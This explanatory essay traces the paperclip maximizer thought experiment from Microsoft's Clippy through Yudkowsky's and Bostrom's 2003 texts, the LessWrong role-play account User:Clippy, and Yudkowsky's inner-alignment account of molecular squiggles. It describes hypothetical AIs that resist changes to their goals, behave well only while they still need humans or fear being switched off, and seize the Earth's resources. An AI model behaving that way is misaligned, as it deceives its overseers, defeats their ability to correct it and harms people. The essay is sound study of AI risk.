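# How "Clippy" became a name for the paperclip maximizer

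## Microsoft's Clippy and the paperclip examples of 2003

Clippy is the cartoon paperclip that Microsoft put into Office 97 to help people write letters and build spreadsheets. It is also a name for the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. (A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else.) People who write about the dangers of AI use the paperclip maximizer to argue that a very intelligent system could wipe out humanity without malice, in pursuit of something almost worthless. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of that argument took place, a paperclip maximizer often gets the name Clippy "in reference to the animated paperclip in older Microsoft Office software".

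The paperclip examples first appeared in 2003, in two short passages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later became one of the best-known voices on AI risk, wrote one in a mailing list message. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the other in a conference paper.

### The Office Assistant

Steven Sinofsky, who helped build Office 97, tells the story of Microsoft's Clippy in chapter 42 of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. When his team studied how people used Office, they kept finding a colleague down the hall who had mastered the software and whom everyone else asked for help. They designed the Office Assistant to fill that role within the program and offered a choice of animated characters, including a dog and a cat. The default was a paperclip officially named Clippit, but the public called it Clippy despite the team's best efforts.

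The Assistant took questions in ordinary language, such as how to print sideways, and matched them to help topics. It also tracked a user's recent actions and used a statistical model to guess what the person was struggling with. This guessing was the hardest part to get right because Office had too many commands for the model to handle. A very simple case turned the character into a joke. When a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the paperclip displayed a message that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused. Sinofsky regards this as the team's central mistake.

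*A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from SIGCIS, a society of historians of computing, reviews users' complaints about the character. Experienced users found it condescending. New users also tired of it after it had made the same suggestion several times, and a Microsoft engineer later admitted that the company had tuned it for first-time use. It interrupted people who were concentrating on something else, and its advice was seldom good enough to justify the interruption.

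Microsoft improved the Assistant in the next release of Office and retired it in the one after that. BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?* reports that it stayed in the software, off by default, until Office 2007 removed it. BGR places the switch-off one release before the retirement in Sinofsky's account, which is firsthand. Microsoft's Clippy was a feeble program meant to help, and it annoyed people because it understood so little of what they were doing, whereas the paperclip maximizer understands nearly everything and has no interest in helping.

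### The two claims behind the example

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives an exact definition: an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility function, the rule that gives every possible outcome a score for the agent to push as high as it can, adds up how long each paperclip lasts:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and each t is one paperclip's lifetime in seconds. One paperclip that lasts two hours scores the same as two that last one hour each. The millionth paperclip adds as much as the first, so the agent never has enough. It would also give up a guaranteed million paperclips for a 50% chance of three million. The sum doesn't include people, so they matter to the agent only insofar as they raise or lower the total. The agent acts on its best estimate of the consequences of its actions, so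 it can be wrong about them and still be a paperclip maximizer.

The idea of a paperclip maximizer rests on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A skilled planner can run a hospital or a fraud, and the thesis extends this to goals that no human would have. Yudkowsky put it this way in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016): "AIs are not automatically nice". He tied this to the falsity of moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth has some motive to act on it. If internalism were true, a machine clever enough to discover what is right would have some motive to do it, and an extremely intelligent paperclip maximizer would be much less plausible.

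Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Someone who wants to sail around the world and someone who wants to open a bakery both need to save money and stay alive. Yudkowsky illustrates this on Econlib with the paperclip maximizer. It does not hate you, he writes, "but you're made out of atoms that it can use to make paperclips".

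The example needs both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality alone allows for a very intelligent machine that pursues paperclips, but the machine might be harmless. If instrumental convergence were true without orthogonality, every advanced AI might gather resources and protect itself, but for goals that people would welcome. The example also needs a machine too powerful for people to stop, which neither thesis supplies. Someone can accept both theses and still find the story far-fetched because they doubt a machine would have that much power.

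### Yudkowsky's message of March 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote about hostile AI to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would radically extend human life and abilities. He said he would be less disturbed if he thought the AIs he had in mind would have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips".

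Yudkowsky mentions the paperclips at the end of a sentence about something else and does not introduce them as a new idea. He worries about how little else such a mind would contain. He expresses the orthogonality thesis in a dozen words. A mind that lacks everything people value except intelligence can still work without limit on something pointless. Instrumental convergence is harder to find, because he does not explain why an AI that makes paperclips would harm anyone, and only the word "hostile" implies that it would. By 2016 he was stressing that such an AI would not hate people, so "hostile" probably describes its effect on people rather than its attitude towards them. He also does not say how the AI got its goal or mention anyone asking for paperclips.

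### Bostrom's two sentences

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the better known of the two papers, discusses superintelligence, by which he means an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The paper takes up six pages of the conference proceedings and mentions paperclips in two sentences. Bostrom describes it as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

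The first example appears in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, where Bostrom warns readers against picturing such a machine as a kind of person. A superintelligence might have the service of humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel or to free itself. It might just as well have a goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist with all its might any attempt to change it. The passage states the orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom does not yet use that name. Great intelligence is compatible with either goal, so someone who knew only that a machine was intelligent could not tell which to expect.

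This resistance is a small part of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom explains later in the paper. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option by how well it serves X. Changing its top goal to Y would make X less likely, so it has no reason to change. Bostrom uses this argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, but by the same reasoning a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal of making paperclips.

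Bostrom makes the argument conditional on the machine having "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". It need not apply to humans, who have competing drives that shift with their state of mind and may have no top goal at all. Anyone who doubts that a real AI would have a single clear goal can reject the argument on that ground, but Bostrom takes the condition as a reason to build machines with an explicit top goal.

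Bostrom mentions paperclips again near the end, where he considers how the development of superintelligence could go wrong. Its creators might decide to build it to serve only a select group, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". This mistake could produce a superintelligence that turns first the whole Earth and then growing parts of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

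In Bostrom's text, nobody orders the AI to make paperclips, unlike in the factory version many people know, where the AI obeys such an order too well. There is also no paperclip company or existing factory whose output the AI is supposed to raise. The only factories are the ones the AI makes out of the planet. Bostrom does not say what the programmers were trying to achieve or what their mistake was. His phrase fits a team that wrote down the wrong goal and, slightly less well, a team that tried to give the machine one goal and found that it had ended up with another. He does not mention in this passage that anyone dies, though a reader can work out what happens to people when all of the Earth becomes factories. Earlier in the paper, he writes that a superintelligence without rivals could kill off all other agents, a power that the two theses leave out.

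Still, the factory version is an understandable misreading, because the worry about an over-literal servant appears elsewhere in the paper. Bostrom suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they intend by a request, so that clumsy wording does not lead to something they would regret. Straight after the paperclips, he describes a subtler failure, a future that looks desirable to us now but turns out to lack things that human flourishing depends on. He then advises us to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". This advice applies to the false utopia, which somebody wished for, but not to the paperclips. A reader who runs these sentences together will think the paperclip machine was granting a foolish wish.

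The paper's conclusion may also surprise readers who know Bostrom as a voice of caution. He argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, above all weapons that use advanced nanotechnology, and that the overall risk seems lowest if people build it "with great care, as soon as possible". In 2003 he used paperclips to show why the choice of goal matters, not to argue for delay.

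### Who came first

Going by public dates, Yudkowsky used the paperclip example more than four months before Bostrom. Yudkowsky sent his message on 11 March 2003. A library catalogue lists Bostrom's conference, in Baden-Baden, as running from 28 July to 2 August, and archived copies of Bostrom's homepage show the paper there on 5 August but not on 29 July.

The gap proves less than it seems to, because people write conference papers well before the conference. Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003, and perhaps as early as late 2002. The paper's reference list dates a work by Yudkowsky to 2003, which suggests that Bostrom was still editing at least the references that year. But the version on his website is slightly revised, so this is weak evidence. The two men could have been writing about paperclips in the same weeks.

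Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work. He cites Yudkowsky for an experiment on whether a confined AI could talk its keepers into releasing it, and for the idea that friendliness should be the top goal. He cites nobody for the paperclips. This is only weak evidence that he thought of them himself, because the illustration is half a sentence long, and people often pick up such things in conversation without footnoting them.

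Yudkowsky has always hedged his claim to the idea. On Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said that it was his as far as he knew. He said people had searched the archives of the mailing list where it plausibly began, and "if it originated there, then I was the first one to say 'paperclips.'" In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had sent either to Extropians or to SL4, a list he had founded. He remembered it as describing molecules in the shape of paperclips. The March 2003 sentence doesn't mention molecules, so he presumably had an earlier message in mind or misremembered this one.

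No such message has been found. A message to SL4 of 29 May 2003 mentions tiny objects, but not paperclips. In the passage that Hibbard (2003) quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an AI meeting its goal with "tiny little micromachined mannequins". By February 2004 Yudkowsky (2004) was discussing "a mind that only wants paperclips" on the same list. Neither message helps establish priority, since both came after March 2003.

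The LessWrong wiki's account of where the paperclip example came from has changed more than once. An early version credited Bostrom, and a later edit credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003. The April 2023 version of the page, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list. Conversations would explain why both men used paperclips within a few months of each other, but Bostrom's paper contains no evidence of them. Yudkowsky's is the earliest public mention that anyone has found, and Bostrom's is the first known use of paperclips in a published argument. It is unknown who first thought of the example, and even if Yudkowsky's message came first, that would not show that Bostrom had read it.

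People still discuss who invented the paperclip example, less for the credit than because the inventor seems to have a special right to explain it, and Yudkowsky has since said that he meant molecular squiggles all along.

Bostrom's paper never mentions Microsoft, Office or a cartoon character, and Yudkowsky's sentence contains no hint of them either. Most people who used a computer in 2003 would have remembered the Office Assistant, so either man may have had it in mind, but there is no evidence of this. LessWrong's wiki says paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build an AI with this goal and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. That explanation came later, but it fits well with Bostrom's description of the goal as "completely arbitrary".

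## The LessWrong account that posed as a paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer was a machine that nobody could stop. In September 2008, Yudkowsky described a much weaker one, a stranger that humanity had to do business with. Less than two years later, someone was posting on LessWrong as a paperclip maximizer of this weaker kind, under the name Clippy. Other members bargained with it, gave it career advice and argued about whether they should talk to it at all.

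### A partner nobody can care about

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the usual story, the players are two arrested criminals, and each can shorten their sentence by testifying against the other. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) calls this version fake because it requires readers to pretend that they don't care about the other prisoner, which people are bad at. Most people would be at least somewhat unhappy to walk free while a partner who kept quiet serves three years.

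In Yudkowsky's replacement, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which wants S as raw material for paperclips. Each side gets one chance to seize extra S for itself, and seizing it destroys some of the supply. This is their only encounter. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't influence it by offering to make paperclips in ours or threatening to destroy them.

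| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | 0 lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If the maximizer cooperates, humans save two billion people by cooperating and three billion by defecting. If it defects, they save nobody by cooperating and one billion by defecting. Defecting saves an extra billion people either way, and it likewise always gets the maximizer one more paperclip. So both defect, which saves one billion people and produces one paperclip, when they could have saved two billion people and produced two paperclips by both cooperating.

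Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make readers indignant that anything would weigh billions of lives against a couple of paperclips. Readers don't feel sorry for someone who goes without a paperclip, and they can't sympathise with the agent itself because Yudkowsky stipulates that it feels no pleasure, hurt or betrayal. They therefore really want to defect while their partner cooperates, which is the preference the game requires.

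One commenter who had taught game theory objected that the numbers in a payoff table already include everything a player cares about, including sympathy, and that most textbooks get this right. Yudkowsky answered that telling students this works about as well as telling a jury to ignore hindsight. He has a point about teaching, but the mathematics of the game was already correct.

Yudkowsky left open what humans should do, and pointed out in the comments that he had not said he would defect. Readers were still arguing about the question about seven years later. One held that two equally rational players with mirror-image preferences will choose alike, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Another replied that a maximizer that defects against a cooperator gets three paperclips, its best possible result, so defecting is hard to call irrational. The disagreement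 turns on what each player knows about how the other decides, which Yudkowsky's story doesn't specify.

The story assumes the orthogonality thesis, since the maximizer plans as well as we do but wants something we find worthless. The maximizer's interest in S is a small example of instrumental convergence, because both sides need the same substance for different purposes. The maximizer has alien values and something to trade, but it isn't overwhelmingly powerful, and it isn't the result of a mistake by human programmers.

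Yudkowsky never uses "Clippy" in the post, only "paperclip maximizer", but readers who argued about the post years later routinely used the nickname. Nobody has established who first called such an agent Clippy. People on LessWrong were using the name by May 2010, when the account was already posting there, and an earlier comment may well contain it.

### A maximizer with a user page

The account had its own page on the old LessWrong wiki, *User:Clippy*, written in character. In a list of questions and answers there, User:Clippy denies being a human or a joke. The character describes itself as a metal-based machine, far smarter than people but "Not intelligent enough to FOOM", forum slang for improving itself at runaway speed. Yudkowsky's story had introduced this limit on power, and a paperclip maximizer as powerful as Bostrom's would have no reason to answer questions on a forum.

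Dated evidence of the account's activity runs from May 2010 to July 2011, though it was probably active for longer. It collected more than 2,000 karma, the points members give one another by voting on comments. One member took this as a sign that the community supported User:Clippy. Another replied that people on LessWrong voted up far more often than down, so a high score mostly showed that an account had been around for a while.

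User:Clippy also used its name as a common noun. It called any paperclip maximizer a "clippy" (plural "clippys") and reserved the capital letter for itself. In *All of Clippy's Comments + Replies*, the forum's collection of the account's writing, it offers "staply" as the parallel word for a staple maximizer. A member called wedrifid replied that he would treat the lower-case "clippy" like any other capitalization mistake.

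The account defined a paperclip more carefully than the joke required. A paperclip must be a metal wire, "inwardly-thrice-bent", that can hold several standard sheets of paper together at an edge without damaging them. Anything too small or weak to do this, such as a clip the size of a molecule, doesn't count, so an agent can't keep raising its total by dividing the same metal into ever smaller clips. If the smallest acceptable clip weighs one gram, a tonne of metal makes at most a million clips, and an agent that wants more has to find more metal.

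User:Clippy keeps its paperclips in a "safe zone", where nothing can unbend them. This makes sense for an agent whose score depends on how long each paperclip lasts, as in Yudkowsky's formula. One reader asked whether User:Clippy was maximizing the number of paperclips, their density or their number multiplied by their duration, and pointed out that any of these might lack a definite value if the universe is infinite. Any agent that adds up value across all of space and time faces this problem.

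User:Clippy's longer posts were mostly about getting money and a place among people. In one, it proposed that humans stop wasting effort on trying to look trustworthy and instead let it keep a database of their commitments and punish anyone who broke them. It said it was suited to this because it was non-human and nobody could stop it. In another, it complained that humans disapprove of literally making money and asked about Bitcoin instead. Wei Dai, who had described a similar currency a decade before Bitcoin, answered politely and said the discussion had prompted him to buy a graphics card and start mining. Another reader paid $480 to use somebody else's card for three months and expected to get between 350 and 1,000 bitcoins from it.

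Later, User:Clippy announced that it wanted to move its "humanoid robot" into human society. The robot looked like a stocky man of 24 to 35, and User:Clippy had found substitutes for the last of its essential metal parts. It wanted cheap lodging in a large American or Canadian city, preferably with a LessWrong member, and a job in engineering or programming. When a possible host asked whether the cutlery and appliances would be safe, User:Clippy offered a deposit equal to the cost of replacing every metal object in the house. It said it had no reason to fall out with the few humans willing to help it, and that wrecking so much for a handful of paperclips would be a waste. In a follow-up post, it reported that two members had contacted it privately.

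Every promise in that exchange depends on User:Clippy's current needs. It behaves well because it needs a room and a reputation, and each is worth more to it than the metal in one kitchen. An agent that no longer needed the humans would lose that reason to behave well. This is a friendlier form of instrumental convergence than usual, because an agent too weak to seize resources pursues the same ends by paying rent, earning wages and being polite.

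### 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips

User:Clippy's best-known bargain was with a member called User:Kevin. User:Clippy would pay $50,000 within about two years, and User:Kevin would produce 10²⁰ kilograms of paperclips in about 50 years. That is about 1/60,000 of the Earth's mass. The world's steelworks make roughly two billion tonnes of steel a year, and at that rate they would need about 50 million years to make enough for the order.

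A real paperclip maximizer might accept this price, absurd as it looks. It would value money only as a way to get paperclips, and a paperclip made in 50 years would count as much as one made today, apart from the years of existence it misses. At a cent each, $50,000 buys five million paperclips now. Kevin's promise has a higher expected yield if his chance of delivering is better than about one in 20 quadrillion. Yudkowsky calls this kind of offer Pascal's mugging. Somebody promises a reward so large that an agent that simply multiplies reward by probability will accept, even though the reward is very unlikely.

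By his own account, Kevin at first thought it ridiculous to play along with something that would prefer to turn everyone into paperclips, but said he would change his mind if it did something as friendly as giving him $50,000. The deal seemed safe enough because he expected humans to be far more powerful than User:Clippy in 50 years. User:Clippy had to pay first and trust him for all that time, with nobody to enforce the contract. One member suggested that User:Clippy ask what would happen if Kevin died before delivery.

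User:Clippy also offered Kevin a second deal: $2,000 within a month for 6 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 100 times the mass of the Earth, within 20 years. Kevin refused, but another member accepted, arguing that technology would advance very quickly. Kevin objected that a promise means something only if the person making it has a realistic chance of keeping it, and that the member was negotiating "on behalf of the future resources of all humanity". The member withdrew and left the negotiating to Kevin. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Kevin's own contract, since nobody knew how to fill his order either, even though it was six million times smaller.

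User:Clippy claimed to have given $1,000 to the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Kevin would cut the remaining price to $48,677.50 if Michael Vassar, the institute's president, confirmed the gift. The credit of $1,322.50 is exactly what $1,000 grows to in two years at 15% interest, so somebody had worked out terms for early payment.

Several members doubted that the gift had happened. Kevin vouched for it, and another member recalled people at the institute confirming it, but added that they might be in on the joke. A sceptic complained that there was no real evidence that any money had moved. Better evidence appeared in July 2011, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still using its old name, published *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). The institute promised to match donations up to $125,000 and thanked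 the 19 backers who had put up the money. "Clippy" is third on the list, between a company called Quixey and Luke Nosek. The list gives no amounts and doesn't mention the contract, so it can't confirm the $1,000, but it shows that the institute was willing to publicly credit Clippy as a donor.

### Companion or threat

Many members enjoyed the account. One told User:Clippy that its comments were "brilliant and witty" and asked how it felt about melting down one paperclip to make two. It approved, as long as both new ones worked. Another said that most trolls don't "pay nearly as much rent in entertainment value". Some also found the conversations useful, because User:Clippy asked about things that people take for granted. It wanted to call every member "they" because it thought the word implied several copies of each member, which it assumed they wanted. When someone explained that many humans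 want children, who are half-copies, it answered that people had sex and raised families for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Evolution gave them desires that resulted in copying genes, without making them want to copy genes.

User:Clippy was just as stubborn about its own goal. One reader suggested that paperclips are structured metal that preserves valuable information. Astronomers count almost every element as a metal, so on this view human brains might be better paperclips than ordinary ones. User:Clippy replied that helium has two protons and is not metallic. It then used the same kind of reasoning to argue that humans, who like to reshape nature, ought to want a universe full of paperclips. Neither convinced the other. The exchange illustrates the orthogonality thesis, under which two capable reasoners can understand each other's arguments and still want different things.

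The critics objected to this charm. One found it weird that people would "pretend it is harmless and cute" when a more powerful version would turn them all into paperclips. He argued that if members took the role-play at face value, they were dealing with a roughly human-level machine that might start improving itself at any minute, and they should switch it off instead of bargaining with it. When Wei Dai asked how anyone could know User:Clippy wouldn't turn them into paperclips once it had the power, it promised that it wouldn't. Asked why not, it said it hadn't meant to refuse anyone who wanted to be turned into a paperclip.

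When another member wrote that, despite their username, they were no threat to human values, User:Clippy asked whether they wouldn't say that even if they were a threat. The same question applies to User:Clippy's own promise. A dangerous maximizer that needed human help would have every reason to make such a promise, so it is almost no evidence of safety.

User:Clippy was often candid about its goals, however. In its collected comments, someone asks what stops it from murdering a person it dislikes, and it replies, "The possibility that they could still contain potential for improving paperclip production." It treated even its own survival as a means of making paperclips. In another thread, it explained that it was not a paperclip itself, and that once it had turned all other available matter and energy into paperclips, its "proud duty" would be to convert its own body too.

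They still found this hard to keep in mind. One member, who understood what a real paperclip maximizer would do, admitted having trouble not treating User:Clippy as human, because it came across as one. Its posts added to that impression. It sorted people into "good humans" and bad ones, took offence at "racist" suspicions about clippys, and once declared that all sentient beings deserved protection, paperclips included. A reader suggested that a strict maximizer might say this to win favour. It might also have been a slip by a human author who wanted the character to be likeable. Another member thought Yudkowsky would have written something much less like ordinary human psychology.

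The role-play also led members to argue about whether a paperclip maximizer could be evil. One said it could no more be evil than a virus or an asteroid, because having a goal is not the same as having a morality. Another replied that anything that talks and behaves like a person is a person, and that this one was evil. The first view is closer to what Yudkowsky had specified in 2008, an agent without feelings of any kind. The second view is also natural, since the character thanked people, got annoyed and looked for a flat.

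Wedrifid, by contrast, accused the person behind User:Clippy of running several accounts and lying about it. He called this an abuse of the site and promised to vote down every comment until the account was abandoned. His complaint was about honesty between humans, and it would have applied equally to an account with any other persona.

### The name in the wiki

Looking up "Clippy" on the old LessWrong wiki led to the article on the paperclip maximizer, which editors have since renamed after squiggles. The article lists User:Clippy among its related pages, as "a non-FOOMed paperclip maximiser trying to talk to humans". According to the article, a maximizer of roughly human intelligence might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them or manufacturing them, and only later make itself smarter. User:Clippy acted out that first stage on the forum. The article also warns that a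 maximizer might not need to make itself smarter, because a system of fairly ordinary intelligence might take over with some narrow trick in a society that had handed most of its work to machines.

LessWrong explains that the nickname refers to Microsoft's animated paperclip, right after remarking that paperclip maximizers had been the subject of much humour on the site. The explanation is unsigned and leaves open who made the connection first. User:Clippy's page never mentions Microsoft and uses "clippy" as shorthand for a paperclip maximizer. But members had noticed the resemblance. One, who thought of the account as a funny inside joke, advised it to "Lose the Microsoft stuff" and stick to ethics and hints about scrap metal.

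## Yudkowsky's statement that he meant molecular squiggles

Neither of the 2003 texts contains the factory version, in which people order an AI to make paperclips and it obeys until it has used up the planet. Yudkowsky has complained about that version since at least 2018. He says that he meant an AI whose makers lose control of its goals, and that the "paperclips" were the size of molecules.

### How the AI got a factory

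Bostrom himself put the AI in charge of a factory. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI built to manage a factory's production is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. *Bostrom's Basilisk* (2017), an essay from the digital art organisation Rhizome, quotes the book's description of how the AI makes paperclips out of the Earth, and after that out of more and more of the universe. Bostrom's 2003 sentence is similar, but in it the AI builds the factories instead of starting out running one. The 2014 version also leaves out the well-meaning programmers and their big mistake, and somebody gives the AI its goal on purpose.

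The book uses the example to show what an AI might do with a goal, so how the AI came by the goal hardly matters there. *Superintelligence 12*, a LessWrong reading guide to the book, lists the paperclip AI under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. Because of instrumental convergence, even an order for ten paperclips could end this way. Once the AI has apparently made ten, it can always become slightly more certain of the count, and an agent with no other goal will choose that over stopping.

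Bostrom has also told the factory version in an interview, calling it a cartoon example. The AI is dumb at first, and the factory's owner is delighted as it improves. Then the AI becomes smart enough to see that it could make more paperclips by taking control away from humans. So people are right to attribute the factory to Bostrom, as long as they don't cite his 2003 paper as the source.

In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) writes that Bostrom imagined a system "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory", and follows this with the 2003 sentence about turning the Earth into manufacturing facilities. But the 2003 paper doesn't describe that task. Bostrom's own website hosts the chapter containing this mistake.

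### Yudkowsky's correction

Yudkowsky gave his version on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He recalled replying to somebody who asked what right people have to constrain smarter minds, which would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky had a lot of sympathy for the sentiment but thought it was factually wrong. He said he had worried that an AI would end up with a random utility function whose highest score came from "a particular kind of tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip".

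On this account, the example was an argument for the orthogonality thesis and had nothing to do with obedience. Paperclips stood for something "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning that even a person willing to welcome very strange futures would see no value in one full of them.

He thought the factory spoiled the example in two ways. It suggests that an AI in an ordinary business might spontaneously wake up, whereas he expected the first artificial general intelligence to come from a laboratory set up to build one. It also requires somebody stupid enough to ask for endless paperclips, which he called a Hollywood plot. He worried instead that researchers would choose a sensible goal and fail to get it into the AI.

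He repeated the correction in a December 2018 tweet, describing a scenario in which people lose control of what the AI wants and its goal happens to be met most efficiently by tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. He returned to it on 27 October 2022, explaining it in terms of inner alignment. According to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, which LessWrong member No77e posted in January 2023, Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that the lesson people usually drew was "false and not valuable".

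In his fullest version, which others have quoted on LessWrong, researchers try to teach an AI something harmless, perhaps to obey orders safely, and it seems to learn. It misbehaves now and then, and they patch each problem they can see. Eventually it understands people well enough to predict what they will reward and what they don't want to hear. Somebody says "slow down", and somebody else points out that two rival countries have already stolen the code. The AI ends up with a goal that grew out of a reward signal in ways nobody understood. The thing that best satisfies this goal, per unit of matter, might be "a tiny molecular structure shaped roughly like a paperclip". Yudkowsky admits that predicting the future is hard, and the paperclip shape is only an example.

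### One AI, two failures

AI researchers distinguish between outer alignment failure, in which developers give an AI the wrong goal or train it to pursue one, and inner alignment failure, in which they train it to pursue one goal and it ends up with another. The same AI can be an example of both.

Suppose a stationery firm wants an AI to run its factory at a profit without hurting anyone or ignoring the managers. The developers train the AI in a simulated factory by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score, but they carelessly make the score the number of paperclips produced. Training succeeds, and the AI ends up with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Once it is powerful enough, it takes over the world's steel, and then everything else. This is an outer failure because the AI has exactly the goal the developers trained for, and a better score would have prevented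 the disaster.

Suppose the developers choose a flawless score that rewards honest profit and penalises injuries and disobedience. The AI does well throughout training. But the score measures only what the AI does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that wants the firm to prosper will keep making loops of wire. So will an AI that has come to care only about loops of wire and knows that managers switch off machines that misbehave. If the developers have unknowingly trained the second kind, it will run the factory well until it no longer needs the firm. Rewriting the score wouldn't fix this inner failure, because nothing was wrong with the score. The developers would need a way to find out, or control, what the AI had learned to want.

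The factory version describes an outer alignment failure, while Yudkowsky says he meant an inner one. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence apply to both cases, because both AIs pursue something worthless and need resources and to stay switched on. The difference matters most to people trying to prevent the disaster.

### Why the shapes are tiny

An AI that cares about loops of wire has no reason to make them large enough to hold paper. Suppose that every item scores one point, whatever its size. A kilogram of metal can then become either of these:

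1,000 g ÷ 1 g = 1,000 ordinary paperclips

1,000 g ÷ 10⁻²¹ g = 10²⁴ molecular ones

A structure of 10⁻²¹ gram weighs about as much as eleven iron atoms. To match the score from one kilogram of these structures with ordinary one-gram clips, the AI would need 10²¹ kilograms of metal, roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. An AI scored by the number of items it makes will therefore make them as small as its goal allows. If it were scored by total weight instead, the size of each item would make no difference. A minimum size, like the one User:Clippy insisted on, would rule squiggles out.

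Yudkowsky gave the same reason in a 2024 discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had posted *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* on LessWrong that July. He compared it to people buying cookies for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars so that they have resources left for more fun. But he did not think his argument depended on the squiggles being small, because "giant squiggles of nickel the size of a solar system" would be just as worthless.

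Ngo agreed that the exact goal wasn't crucial. He used squiggles because nobody could mistake them for something valuable, which made them convenient to argue about. But he said he would revise his view if Yudkowsky didn't consider them a central example of what a misaligned superintelligence might want, and he asked for a rough probability. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day. He put the odds that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at "maybe 1:3 against", or a one in four chance.

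He thought this figure might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Shifting the odds by two orders of magnitude each way gives a range from about 1 in 300 to 97%, so it is barely an estimate. It is also conditional on there being a superintelligence that nobody controls, and does not include the probability of that. Taken at face value, it means such an AI would usually want something other than squiggles.

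Yudkowsky had suggested giant mechanical clocks as a more complicated goal. Ngo replied that clocks aren't very complicated, and asked whether an AI's goals could be as intricate as a person's preferences about how civilization should be organised. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't shock him if they were far more intricate than human goals. He said training might give an AI preferences much faster than evolution and experience gave them to people, and some of these might survive the AI's own reflection, though he thought that much less likely. Stray detail might also get into the process by which the AI first reflects on its goals, and then stay there.

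Ngo's question matters because an AI that wants many things might happen to want something people value. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that this possibility is not reassuring. An AI with one goal is easier to describe than one that wants paperclips, staples and ninety-eight other things, but he says the outcome is the same unless one of the hundred is "galaxies full of fun-having sentient beings who care about each other". He compares this to monkeys typing Shakespeare, for whom a hundred attempts are practically as hopeless as one. The comparison works if an AI's goals are close to random. If training on human writing makes humane goals much more likely, the chance of getting them depends on how unlikely they were to begin with. Yudkowsky answers that they would still be practically impossible, which his critics dispute.

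### What he meant in 2003

Yudkowsky's claim that he meant a loss of control has better support than his claim that he meant molecular shapes. His March 2003 message fits his later explanation because nobody in it orders any paperclips, but it doesn't describe an AI escaping its makers' control either. The claim about molecular shapes rests on his memory of a message that nobody has found. When he quoted himself on the podcast, he was recalling words from about fifteen years earlier.

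Yudkowsky's other examples also involved tiny objects, which makes that memory more believable. In May 2003, he imagined tiny, micromachined mannequins. In June 2006, he argued with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard on the SL4 mailing list about an AI that makes tiny smiling faces, and Hibbard preserved the exchange.

Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that a superintelligence should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky objected that an AI trained on smiles might fill space with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this inconsistent, because he thought an AI clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

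Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell human smiles from smiley faces, but doubted that it would sort them the way its makers wanted. In his example, the AI trains on three smiles marked as good examples and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad ones. It is then shown two more human smiles and three smiley faces. "Count human smiles" and "count anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen training examples, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the makers had in mind. He compared this to a neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days instead. More computing power wouldn't help, because the missing information is about what people want and isn't in the pictures.

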